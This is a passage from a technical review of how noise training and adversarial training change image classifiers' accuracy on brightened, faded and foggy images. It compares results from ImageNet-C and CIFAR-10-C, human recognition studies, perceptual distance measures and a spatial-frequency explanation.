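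### Noise training on ImageNet, in memory and on file

On ImageNet, Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, with noise levels up to 0.4. They tested it on images corrupted in memory and again on the released JPEG files. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, reprint the averages for the released files. In percent, the accuracies are:

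| | In memory: vanilla | In memory: noise-trained | Released files: vanilla | Released files: noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, average | 68.6 | 68.8 | 66.0 | 67.1 |
| Fog, average | 60.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 52.3 |
| Contrast, average | 45.2 | 39.0 | 35.9 | 35.8 |
| Contrast, severity 3 | 53.9 | 47.6 | 42.0 | 42.4 |
| Contrast, severity 4 | 30.7 | 17.3 | 16.2 | 13.1 |
| Contrast, severity 5 | 9.7 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.1 |

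When the corruptions are applied in memory, noise training lowers average contrast accuracy by 6.2 points and leaves brightness accuracy unchanged. Clean accuracy falls by only 1.7 points, from 75.9% to 74.2%, so about 4.5 points of the contrast drop come from greater sensitivity to contrast changes. On the released files, the average contrast drop disappears, although a 3-point drop remains at severity 4.

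Ford and colleagues attribute the lower accuracies on the released files to JPEG compression artefacts. Compression may also explain why the noise-trained model's shortfall on contrast disappears on those files. In their results, the vanilla model loses 9 points on contrast between the two versions, while the noise-trained model loses only 3. Noise training also raised accuracy on the benchmark's separate JPEG corruption from 56.2% to 63.6%. The released low-contrast images are also compressed, so the noise-trained model's advantage on compressed images probably offsets its weakness on low-contrast ones.

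Rusak and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They fine-tuned (further trained) an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50 on batches of half noisy and half clean images. With the noise level that worked best overall, accuracy stayed at 39% on contrast and 68% on brightness, and fell from 46% to 44% on fog. But they tested on the released files, where the noise-trained model of Ford and colleagues also did no worse on average than its normally trained counterpart. The better result could come from the gentler training, the choice of files, or both.

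CIFAR-10-C offers a cleaner comparison because Hendrycks and Dietterich released it without JPEG compression. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained small ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, some with noise and some adversarially, and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. The network trained with neither averaged 76.4% accuracy on contrast changes. Accuracy fell to 58.4% when they added noise to every training image, and to 66.3% when they added it to only half. Keeping half the images clean therefore recovered nearly half of the lost accuracy.

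Kireev and colleagues attribute the harm from adding noise to every training image to what they call σ-overfitting. A model trained at only one noise level does best at about that level, and its loss rises again on cleaner images. Adversarial training did not show this effect in their tests. Ford and colleagues' scheme, which draws noise levels at random, lies somewhere in between.

### Adversarially trained ImageNet networks

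Ford and colleagues could not test adversarial training on ImageNet because no public model was robust enough. Rusak and colleagues did so a year later, using two networks that other researchers had trained and released. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

| | Brightness | Contrast | Fog | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, vanilla | 68.0 | 39.1 | 45.8 | 39.2 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 51.1 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
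| ResNet-152, vanilla | 71.2 | 42.8 | 49.1 | 45.0 |
| ResNet-152, adversarially trained | 58.8 | 9.3 | 4.6 | 35.0 |

For the adversarially trained networks, even overall average accuracy falls, by 10 points each, and accuracy on contrast and fog falls by 31 to 45 points. The compressed files do not offset these losses, although they did for the noise-trained model. The ResNet-152 also has extra layers that remove noise from its internal signals, so part of its result may come from the design, but the ResNet-50's losses are almost the same.

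Lower clean accuracy explains much of the adversarially trained ResNet-50's lower accuracy on brightened images. It classifies 60.5% of clean images correctly, against 76.1% for the vanilla model. On brightened images, it keeps 84% of its clean accuracy, slightly less than the vanilla model's 89%. The gap is much larger on low-contrast images, where it keeps 13% and the vanilla model keeps 51%.

Both networks improved on a few corruptions. For example, the robust ResNet-50 classified 53.4% of pixelated images correctly, against 44.8% for the vanilla one. The overall results are still much worse than on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training had raised average accuracy. Kireev and colleagues point out that earlier studies used published robust models without adjusting the perturbation radius, and that the usual radius is far too large for improving accuracy on corrupted images.

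### The effect of the perturbation radius

Kireev and colleagues therefore trained a series of CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in the ℓ2 radius used in training. A radius of 0 means ordinary training. All figures are percentages averaged over the five severities.

| ℓ2 radius ε | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 59.3 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
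| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| All 15 corruptions | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Average accuracy is highest at a radius of 0.1 and then declines. Accuracy on contrast and fog falls with the first increase in radius and does not recover, so every radius that improves the average lowers accuracy on these two corruptions. Accuracy on brightness hardly changes up to a radius of 0.05 and then declines.

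The first step, a radius of 0.01, lets an adversary change one colour value of one pixel by about two and a half steps out of 255, or spread an equally small change over the whole image. Contrast reduction at severity 5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by 9.5 on average, nearly a thousand times as far. Yet training at this radius lowers accuracy on contrast-reduced images by 4 points. It also raises accuracy on Gaussian noise by 12 points, so training against small changes can raise or lower accuracy on much larger ones.

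The distance a corruption moves an image does not explain how accuracy changes. Brightness at severity 5 moves images by 13.0 on average, further than contrast does, but harms the robust models much less. Fog and brightness move images about equally far at most severities, as Kireev and colleagues observe, but fog lowers accuracy much more.

Clean accuracy separates the two cases. At a radius of 0.1 it is 93.6%, against 95.1% for the vanilla model, so the robust model starts 1.5 points behind. Kireev and colleagues do not split the shortfall themselves, but the split follows from their published accuracies by subtraction:

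brightness: 93.3 − 92.0 = 1.3 = 1.5 − 0.2

contrast: 76.4 − 63.5 = 12.9 = 1.5 + 11.4

The robust model is less accurate than the vanilla model on brightened images only because it is less accurate on clean ones. Brightening lowers its accuracy by 1.6 points and the vanilla model's by 1.8. Reducing contrast lowers the robust model's accuracy by 30.1 points and the vanilla model's by 18.7, so the difference in clean accuracy explains little more than a tenth of the gap on those images.

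The next table shows the same subtraction for the other training methods that Kireev and colleagues tested. The first column of figures gives the loss in clean accuracy relative to the vanilla model. The others give the extra drop, which is the shortfall left after subtracting that loss. All figures are in percentage points.

| Training | Lost clean accuracy | Extra drop, brightness | Extra drop, fog | Extra drop, contrast |
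|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ℓ2 radius 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| RLAT | 2.0 | −0.2 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| AdvProp | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 7.4 |
| Noise on half the images | 1.9 | 0.2 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| Noise on every image | 2.6 | −0.3 | 14.4 | 15.4 |

RLAT is a form of adversarial training that also perturbs the signals inside the network. AdvProp trains on both clean and adversarial images, with separate normalisation layers for each kind to rescale the network's internal signals. At test time, it uses only the normalisation layers for clean images.

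For brightness, every method's extra drop is within 0.3 points of zero. Differences that small may be due to chance, because when Kireev and colleagues trained RLAT with three random starts, even its average over all corruptions had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. For contrast, every method has an extra drop of at least 7 points.

AdvProp loses no accuracy on fog and the least of the five on contrast, although accuracy on fog and contrast otherwise rises and falls together. The damage therefore seems to depend on how the network normalises its signals as well as on the training images. In exchange, AdvProp gives up some protection against noise, scoring 77.0% on Gaussian noise compared with 83.4% for ordinary ℓ2 adversarial training.

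Adversarial training raises average accuracy on the four digital corruptions from 79.2% to 82.6%, but lowers accuracy on contrast by 12.9 points. Large gains on pixelation and JPEG compression outweigh that loss. Kireev and colleagues write that adversarial training helps with each type of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), but for the digital group this is true only on average.

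Networks adversarially trained at the radius most common in research on attacks lose much of their accuracy on low-contrast images, whichever version of the training is used. *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (Levi, Attias and Kontorovich, 2021) compares plain adversarial training with two popular refinements, TRADES and MART, on large CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, about 8/255. TRADES penalises the network when its predictions for an image and its attacked copy disagree, and MART gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies. The three models correctly classify 83.6% to 85.1% of clean images and 80.8% to 83.3% of brightened images, but only 41.2% to 43.3% of low-contrast ones.

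Levi and colleagues proposed a method, DIAL, which trains the network's internal features so that a second classifier cannot distinguish attacked images from clean ones. DIAL is more accurate than the other three methods on all eighteen corruptions, with 87.1% on brightness and 48.8% on contrast. As with the other methods, its accuracy is lowest on contrast and second lowest on fog. Levi and colleagues did not test a vanilla model on the corruptions, so the shortfall cannot be calculated from their figures. As a rough comparison, the three established methods' accuracy fell by about 42 points from clean images to reduced-contrast ones, more than twice the drop for the vanilla model of Kireev and colleagues.

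### Brightness on handwritten digits

Brightness changes do harm some adversarially trained models. Rusak and colleagues also tested networks on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted pictures of handwritten digits. A network with standard training classified 88% of the brightened digits correctly, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which has the same design, classified only 27% correctly. Their accuracies on clean digits are 99.1% and 98.5%, so nearly all of the 61-point gap comes from the adversarially trained network's greater sensitivity to brightness.

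Two other robust digit classifiers also did worse on brightness changes than vanilla networks with the same architecture. The one with a certified defence scored 11%, compared with 34% for its vanilla counterpart, and the one trained against ℓ2 attacks scored 72%, compared with 95%. Noise training instead raised accuracy from 88% to 98%.

Almost every pixel in the digit images is either black or white, so a network can resist small changes by treating all values below some threshold as black. Ford and colleagues report that the digit network of Mądry and colleagues seems to have learned to do this. If added brightness raises the black background above the threshold, the network can no longer separate it from the strokes. That would explain why accuracy collapses on brightness in particular. The result would also be weak evidence about photographs, where this shortcut isn't available because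 pixels take many intermediate values.

### Recent models and vision-language encoders

Researchers trained the networks measured above between about 2017 and 2021. More recent results on ImageNet classifiers are broadly consistent with those measurements, though they rarely report brightness or contrast separately. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares a standard model with two adversarially trained ones on ImageNet-C and finds that the standard model is more accurate for most corruption types and severities.

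Other papers report averages that could hide a large loss on contrast. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) averages its CIFAR-10-C results over nineteen corruptions and reports a gain of 0.57% over the next-best method, plain adversarial training. Such averages can be close even when accuracy on one corruption differs widely. In Kireev and colleagues' results, average accuracy differs by one point between radii of 0.05 and 0.2, but accuracy on fog differs by more than nine points.

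*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) studied vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many applications. It found that fine-tuning on noise neither helped nor hurt accuracy on blurred images, and that the same was true of fine-tuning on blur and testing on noise. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. This agrees with the mild effects that Rusak and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned a pretrained network on noise. However, the tests covered only noise and blur, and noise training had hurt the older models most on other kinds of corruption.

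The clearest recent evidence on brightness and contrast comes from systems that caption images. Many of them process images with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. Several groups have fine-tuned CLIP adversarially to protect these systems from attack. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) compares the original CLIP with two of these fine-tuned versions, FARE and Sim-CLIP, and with a robust encoder trained on a larger scale. Each encoder feeds the same kind of language model, which writes captions for corrupted photographs.

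With the original CLIP, caption scores fell by 4% on brightened images, 14% on foggy ones and 31% on low-contrast ones. With the three robust encoders, they fell by 7% to 20% on brightened images, 57% to 84% on foggy ones and 94% to 96% on low-contrast ones. After a 95% drop, the captions no longer usefully describe the image. Each drop is relative to the same system's score on clean images, so a lower starting point cannot explain the difference.

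The three corruptions rank in the same order as they did for the older classifiers, but the robust encoders are also more sensitive to brightness than the original. Larger-scale training seems to help with brightness but not with contrast. The larger robust encoder had the smallest brightness drop of the three encoders, 7%, but still lost 96% on contrast. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) found that adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP's image encoder markedly less sensitive to slight variations in pixel values, which are all that is left of the image in a severely faded photograph.

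## Whether severely altered images can still be recognised

If nobody could classify the brightened or faded images, a robust model's errors on them would need no further explanation. Li and colleagues conjectured something like this about TSS but did not test it. Because the conjecture is about the images rather than the training, researchers can check it with human viewers, other networks and measures of how much an image has changed.

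### Unnoticed changes and recognisable objects

People often confuse two standards for an acceptable alteration when discussing robustness. A change can be imperceptible, meaning that a viewer does not notice it, or label-preserving, meaning that the object stays recognisable even if the change is obvious, as when fog covers a photograph of a dog. The small limits used in adversarial training, such as 8 steps out of 255, are meant to keep changes imperceptible. Corruption benchmarks such as ImageNet-C were only meant to preserve the label, so a visible brightness change in ImageNet-C is a flaw only if it hides the object.

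Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, call a perturbation safe if it preserves the true class and unsafe if it changes it. Only a safe perturbation can be adversarial by their definition. If an alteration changes what the picture shows, a classifier that keeps its old answer is wrong. They count common corruptions such as noise and blur as safe, even when they are very large.

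The same definition gives a strong argument against testing with extreme corruptions. A contrast factor of zero turns every photograph into a flat colour. Neither a person nor a program could recognise the original object in it, so a wrong answer would not be evidence of poor robustness. At factors slightly above zero, the benchmark still counts every wrong answer as an error, even if the original label no longer describes anything visible. Differences between models may then reflect how well they guess. For example, contrast reduction keeps the average colour, so a model could beat chance on CIFAR-10 by answering "ship" or "aeroplane" whenever the picture is mostly blue.

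Researchers disagree about whether benchmark images are altered so severely that they can no longer be recognised. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests methods of steering a vision model's internal representations, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage "often obscures the target object". Its illustrations show fog, frost and Gaussian noise. *MoireDB* (2025), which presents a set of computer-generated interference patterns for training, states that such corruptions do not stop people from identifying images accurately. Both papers judge all corruption types together, although the answer could easily differ between brightness and contrast.

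### People's accuracy at reduced contrast

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) measured how well people recognise faded photographs. Each observer sat in a dark room, with a chin rest fixing the viewing distance. A photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a patch of noise, and the observer had 1.5 seconds to click on one of sixteen categories, such as dog, car or chair. The brief exposure and the noise limit feedback processing in the brain, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process each image in a single pass. In the contrast experiment, three observers each saw 1,280 photographs, 160 at each of eight contrast levels.

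The photographs were grey, and the contrast formula was

x′ = c x + (1 − c)/2

for pixel values x between 0 and 1. This shrinks the image towards mid-grey, while the benchmark shrinks it towards its own mean. Both formulas multiply every difference between pixels by c, so the levels correspond approximately to the benchmark's severities:

| Contrast shown to people | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
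| 50% | milder than severity 1 | severity 2 |
| 30% | severity 2 | severity 4 |
| 15% | between severities 3 and 4 | severity 5 |
| 10% | severity 4 | beyond severity 5 |
| 5% | severity 5 | beyond severity 5 |
| 3% and 1% | beyond severity 5 | beyond severity 5 |

*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, reports that at full contrast the average observer and two of the three networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, were right 91% to 94% of the time. People fell to chance, which is 6.25% with sixteen categories, only at 1% contrast, a fifth of the contrast that ImageNet-C leaves at severity 5.

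People may still do poorly at severity 5. In a run with photographs saved as JPEG files, observers scored 86.6% at full contrast, 47.6% at one reduced level and 20.8% at a lower one. Since people scored at chance at 1% contrast, the 20.8% must come from a contrast of at least 3%, and the 47.6% from at least 5%. If accuracy falls steadily with contrast, people named no more than about half of the objects at 5%. ImageNet-C images are also JPEG files, so the comparison is fair in that respect. It gives some support to the damage explanation for the benchmark's faintest images.

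However, the test was demanding because the observers saw each image for only 200 milliseconds. Geirhos and colleagues expect that trained people with unlimited time would match the networks on undistorted images, which the observers in the experiment did not. Someone who can study a faded picture will probably recognise more than these observers did, and the lack of colour may also have made recognition harder for them. On the other hand, they had to choose among only sixteen categories, whereas a network tested on ImageNet-C must choose among 1,000, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. People may still be able to recognise a dog in an image that has been altered well past the point where they could identify its breed.

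Geirhos and colleagues compared people with ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet in 2018. They found that people were only slightly better at recognising low-contrast images, but much better with noisy and blurred ones. Reduced contrast is thus one of the alterations on which ordinary networks come closest to human performance, which makes the large losses of adversarially trained models on low-contrast images more striking.

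The experiment cannot show how brightness affects recognition, because Geirhos and colleagues did not test it. They also removed the 5% of photographs that were unusually bright or dark, since observers adapt to the average brightness of the screen and might find such pictures harder to recognise.

### How much visual change people tolerate

Brightness needs a different kind of scale, because the same added amount can ruin one photograph and improve another. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, therefore measured the visible damage to each picture instead of the setting that produced it. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), which models the human visual system and estimates how much information a viewer can extract from the altered image, as a fraction of the information in the original. The visual change is

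Δ = 1 − VIF

with Δ set to zero if the alteration is invisible or improves the picture. A value of 1 means that no visual information is left.

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and judged whether it showed a car. For every type of alteration, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image. They then sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the point at which accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals. These are the limits they found:

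| | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

A worked example in the same paper puts the ImageNet brightness limit at 0.80 instead of 0.87. With either figure, people stayed accurate even when images lost much of their visual information, and they tolerated a greater loss from brightness changes than from contrast changes. Reducing contrast on ImageNet began to change individual answers at 0.28, but average accuracy held until 0.77, so the changed answers must have gone from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong.

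Based on these limits, Hu and colleagues require that an alteration should not affect a classifier's decisions if it does not affect people's. Unlike a limit on pixel changes, this rule covers alterations that everyone can see. It does not require correct answers on pictures that people can no longer use.

In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the method to 7,718 participants, sixteen categories and fourteen corruptions, including brightness but not contrast. They collected about 70,000 answers on corrupted pictures and 50,000 on originals. For each corruption, they divided the range of visual change, from no damage to total loss, into 40 intervals, computed accuracy in each and fitted a smooth falling curve. The area under the curve gives the average accuracy over the whole range.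 People's accuracy fell slowly at first, then quickly after a turning point whose position depended on the corruption.

In their survey of the benchmark images, most of ImageNet-C's brightened images have a visual change between 0.4 and 0.8. Hu and colleagues found no loss of human accuracy in that range, even on the lower of their two figures. Most of these images are therefore recognisable, at least to someone deciding whether they show a car. The survey pools all five severities, so a minority of badly washed-out pictures could lie beyond the limit, and these would tend to come from severity 5.

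Shen and colleagues also tested 21 models, four of them adversarially trained. No model matched human accuracy over the full range of visual change, though a few did better than people at particular levels, mostly by small margins. Since people could recognise images that the models got wrong, the models' failures can't be explained only by the images being too altered to recognise.

Online experiments provide weaker evidence on this question because participants' screens differ in brightness and contrast, and nobody controls the light in the room. Geirhos and colleagues avoided this problem by testing in a laboratory, but they had only three observers for contrast, all male students. The contrast thresholds also can't be matched to fixed benchmark severities, because the same contrast factor removes more visual information from some pictures than from others.

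### Pixel distance and perceptual distance

Measures of image distance can cover all the benchmark's corruptions without any viewers, but they may disagree badly. Kireev and colleagues compared the ℓ2 distance with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which runs both images through a trained network and compares the signals inside it:

d(x, x′)² = Σ αₗ ‖φₗ(x) − φₗ(x′)‖²

Here φₗ(x) is the output of layer l for image x. The weights αₗ come from human judgements about which of two pictures looks more like a third. Two images are close under LPIPS if the network represents them similarly, even if many pixel values differ.

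These are average distances between clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images at severity 5:

| Corruption | ℓ2 distance | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 12.95 | 0.132 |
| Snow | 12.17 | 0.227 |
| Frost | 10.26 | 0.266 |
| Fog | 10.20 | 0.332 |
| Contrast | 9.51 | 0.386 |
| Impulse noise | 8.20 | 0.452 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.34 | 0.359 |
| Defocus blur | 2.98 | 0.153 |
| JPEG compression | 2.38 | 0.153 |

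Of the fifteen corruptions, brightness has the largest ℓ2 distance but the smallest LPIPS distance. Contrast has the second-largest LPIPS distance, after impulse noise. Even at severity 3, its LPIPS distance is 0.143, more than that of brightness at severity 5. Brightening an image therefore changes its pixel values a lot but changes the network features that LPIPS compares only a little, while fading it changes those features much more.

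Kireev and colleagues found that LPIPS tracks the vanilla model's error rate across severities more closely than ℓ2 distance does, except for noise, so it is a reasonable candidate for measuring damage. If damage explained the robust model's errors, LPIPS should predict those errors too. The next table lists the LPIPS distances, averaged over the five severities, with the accuracies of the vanilla model and the model adversarially trained at radius 0.1.

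| Corruption | Average LPIPS | Vanilla accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.055 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| Fog | 0.160 | 88.5 | 77.5 |
| Contrast | 0.171 | 76.4 | 63.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.245 | 47.1 | 83.4 |

For the vanilla model, accuracy falls as the distance grows. The robust model, however, does much better on noisy images than on foggy or faded ones, even though the noisy images have changed the most. The distance is therefore a fair guide to which corruptions are hard for a vanilla model, but not for a robust one.

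LPIPS is not a neutral measure, however, because Kireev and colleagues computed it with a network trained in the ordinary way. It therefore partly reflects how much an alteration disturbs a vanilla model, which may help explain why it fits the vanilla model's errors so closely. A large LPIPS distance also doesn't show that an object has disappeared, since the robust model still reached 83.4% accuracy on noisy images.

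### Safe and unsafe directions

A distance of this kind cannot show whether a change alters the label, because that depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. Muthukumar and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a rose hip and four alterations of equal ℓ∞ size, meaning that the largest change to any pixel value is 240 steps out of 255 in each. The picture still shows a rose hip after Gaussian noise, motion blur or a change of saturation, but the fourth alteration turns it into a picture of a different class. Any limit on ℓ∞ size that allows the first three alterations therefore also allows the fourth.

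Their alternative, projected displacement, measures how far a perturbation δ carries the image x towards another class:

d(x, δ) = the largest value of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u) over all unsafe directions u

A direction u is unsafe if moving the image x far enough along it changes the true class, and g(x, u) is how far x can move before this happens. The product ⟨δ, u⟩ is the part of the perturbation δ that points along u. Nobody knows the true class of every possible image, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the unsafe directions from the lines that join x to training images of other classes. They report that, on ImageNet, perturbations with low values of the measure include heavy noise, blur and compression but exclude changes that alter the label.

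The definition treats contrast reduction and brightness shifts differently. If two unrelated photographs of different classes have the same average colour and overall contrast, reducing the first to a fraction c of its contrast moves it (1 − c)/2 of the way towards the second, measured along the line between them. At c = 0.05, that is 47.5%. A uniform brightness shift without clipping doesn't move it along this line at all. By this measure, contrast reduction is more dangerous, because it moves a photograph towards flat grey, which lies partway to every other photograph.

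The definition still does not account for how fading changes an image. Muthukumar and colleagues assume that every image in the permitted domain has one true class, but a photograph that loses its contrast approaches a blank image rather than a picture of something else. Neither "safe" nor "unsafe" quite fits that case. Deciding when the label stops applying still requires a viewer, or some other evidence that the object is there.

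### The argument from the vanilla model

A vanilla model can provide that evidence. If it classifies most of a set of altered images correctly, information about the object must have survived in them, regardless of their measured distance from the originals. If a vanilla model has accuracy V′ and a robust model has accuracy R′ on the same images, the shortfall V′ − R′ is the minimum fraction of images that the vanilla model classifies correctly and the robust model gets wrong.

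There is a strong argument that severely brightened images can still be recognised. In Li and colleagues' ImageNet test at severity 5, at least 21% of the images defeated TSS but not the vanilla model. The vanilla model kept about three quarters of its clean accuracy, so the brightening had left most of the usable content in place. On CIFAR-10-C, vanilla models lose even less accuracy. Most of ImageNet-C's brightened images are also within the range that people tolerate.

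Most CIFAR-10-C images can also still be recognised after the contrast change at severity 5, where the vanilla model of Ford and colleagues reached 85.7% accuracy. If it guessed at random among the ten classes whenever it failed to recognise an object, it must have recognised about 84% of the objects. Damage to the images therefore cannot explain why the adversarially trained model scored 30 points lower and the noise-trained models more than 60 points lower. Li and colleagues' vanilla model also scored much lower, but one successful classifier is enough to show that the images still contain the information needed to recognise the objects.

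On ImageNet-C, the argument works for moderate contrast reduction but not for the most severe. At severity 4, with images corrupted in memory, Ford and colleagues' noise-trained model misclassified at least 13% of the images while their vanilla model classified those same images correctly. At severity 5, both models scored below 10%, and even AugMix, the best method in Li and colleagues' test, reached only 11.6%. All of these scores exceed chance, which is 0.1% with 1,000 classes, so some information remains in some of the images. For the rest, the low scores don't show whether the object has gone or these models just couldn't find it.

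Some evidence favours the second reading. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on individual distortions, including reduced contrast, and each network then beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had seen. Models trained on varied contrast also score well on the benchmark's contrast corruption. An ordinary network's failure on faded pictures is therefore weak evidence that the pictures lack the information needed to recognise them.

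A further problem is that image damage does not easily explain why robust models do worse than vanilla ones, even if it explains low accuracy. An image with no usable content reduces every classifier to guessing, so the gap between the models should close as the damage becomes total. It nearly does at severity 5 of ImageNet-C contrast, and the large shortfalls occur where the vanilla model still succeeds. Partial damage could hurt one model more than the other, but the cause would then be the kind of information each model uses.

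### Cues that people cannot see

A defender of the damage explanation can reply that a vanilla model may succeed by using traces that people can't see. If so, a correct answer shows that the file still contains information about the label, but not that the picture still shows the object. A robust model that ignores such traces might even be working as intended.

In the contrast experiment, VGG-16 still classified 17.5% of images correctly at 1% contrast, nearly three times the chance rate. An image stored at that contrast has only three or four grey levels, each one step apart. People and the other two networks, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, were at chance at 1%. VGG-16 also beat people at 3%. Geirhos and colleagues tested the network on 1,120 images per contrast level, too many for luck to explain the result. But the advantage was fragile. Saving the images as JPEG files lowered VGG-16's average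 accuracy over all contrast levels by 8.8 points, compared with 2.7 for people.

Shen and colleagues also found that three of their best models did better than people on images with very heavy Gaussian noise, where the visual change was above 0.85. One of the three was adversarially trained, so vanilla models are not the only ones that use information people miss. People responded to Gaussian and uniform noise in much the same way, but the models did better with uniform noise when the damage was heavy.

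Networks also make different mistakes from people, even at the same overall accuracy. As contrast fell, all three networks in the 2017 study increasingly gave answers from just a few categories, while people continued to spread theirs over all sixteen. Similar accuracy on low-contrast images therefore does not show that a network and a person recognised them in the same way.

The reply is therefore persuasive for the faintest images, roughly those at or below the 5% contrast of ImageNet-C's severity 5, but much less so for the rest. People tolerate most of the benchmark's brightness changes, so no hidden cue is needed to explain the vanilla model's success on those images. In the 2018 study, people did slightly better than the ordinary networks at low contrast in general, so visible content was enough to achieve the networks' accuracy. Even the strongest contrast reduction in CIFAR-10-C leaves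 strong edges about a dozen brightness steps high, which is clearly visible.

Fading damages a photograph differently from clipping. An image editor can stretch a faded photograph back to full contrast, but it cannot restore clipped detail this way. At severity 5 of ImageNet-C, the stretched image would look like a poster printed in a few tones, but many objects would probably be easy to name. Yet adversarially trained photograph classifiers lose far more accuracy on faded images than on brightened ones.

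## Reliance on coarse image structure

Noise training and adversarial training help networks with noise and many blurs but hurt them on fog and contrast changes. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*: the training teaches networks to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patches of light and dark. Such networks would cope better with noise, which mostly spoils detail, and worse with anything that disturbs the broad patches.

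### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness varies across an image. A sky that slowly darkens from the horizon upwards has a low spatial frequency, while fur and gravel have high ones. The Fourier transform makes the idea exact by writing each colour channel as a sum of waves. For a channel x of N × N pixels,

F(u, v) = Σ x(a, b) e^(−2πi(ua + vb)/N)

where the sum runs over all pixel positions (a, b). The result gives the strength and position of the wave that completes u cycles across the image and v cycles down it. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so its fastest wave has 16 cycles and alternates between light and dark at every pixel. When u and v are both zero, the exponential equals 1 everywhere and F(0, 0) is simply the sum of all pixel values, N² times the mean m. The zero frequency therefore holds the channel's average brightness and no information about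 where anything is.

In photographs, the low spatial frequencies, which carry coarse structure, are much stronger than the high ones, which carry fine detail. Pixel noise is equally strong at every frequency, so a moderate amount hides the fine detail and leaves the coarse structure nearly intact. Training on noisy images therefore rewards a network for ignoring fine detail.

Ordinary networks can make good use of fine detail. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on images with either the high or the low spatial frequencies removed. Accuracy was above 30% with only the lowest frequencies, which left images that looked like blobs of colour. It reached 50% with only the high frequencies, although the researchers had to amplify those images before a person could see anything in them.

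### The tests behind the account

Yin and colleagues first measured which frequencies each corruption affects. They subtracted each original CIFAR-10 image from its corrupted version at severity 3, took the Fourier transform of the difference and averaged its magnitude over the test images. Gaussian noise was spread evenly over all frequencies, while the changes caused by fog and contrast were concentrated at low frequencies.

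They then measured how sensitive three CIFAR-10 networks were to each frequency: a standard model, one trained with noise and one trained adversarially. They added a single wave of fixed strength (an ℓ2 norm of 4) to 1,000 test images, recorded the error rate, and repeated this for every wave to build a heat map. The standard model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Both robust models did far better at high frequencies, but their region of low error around the lowest frequencies was smaller than the standard model's. A noise-trained ImageNet network showed the same tradeoff.

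The difference is clearer with random noise confined to one band of frequencies. Yin and colleagues scaled this noise to an ℓ2 norm of 8. The vanilla model had less than half the error rate of either robust model when the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, with at most one cycle in each direction, but the robust models did much better than the vanilla model on high-frequency noise.

These tests show that robust training is associated with sensitivity to slow waves. To see whether a preference for coarse structure is enough to cause the losses, Yin and colleagues trained otherwise ordinary networks with either a low-pass or a high-pass filter in front, without noise or attacks. The low-pass filter removes fine detail. The high-pass filter is very mild. By their definition, it removes only one row and one column of the spectrum, which contain the zero frequency and the waves that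 run exactly across or down the image. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over the five severities, with the ImageNet images corrupted in memory.

| | CIFAR-10: vanilla | Low-pass | High-pass | ImageNet: vanilla | Low-pass | High-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 90.0 | 92.8 | 69.8 | 62.1 | 69.2 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 44.5 | 34.7 | 49.1 |
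| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 57.2 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 74.5 | 53.7 | 42.9 | 48.9 | 38.4 |
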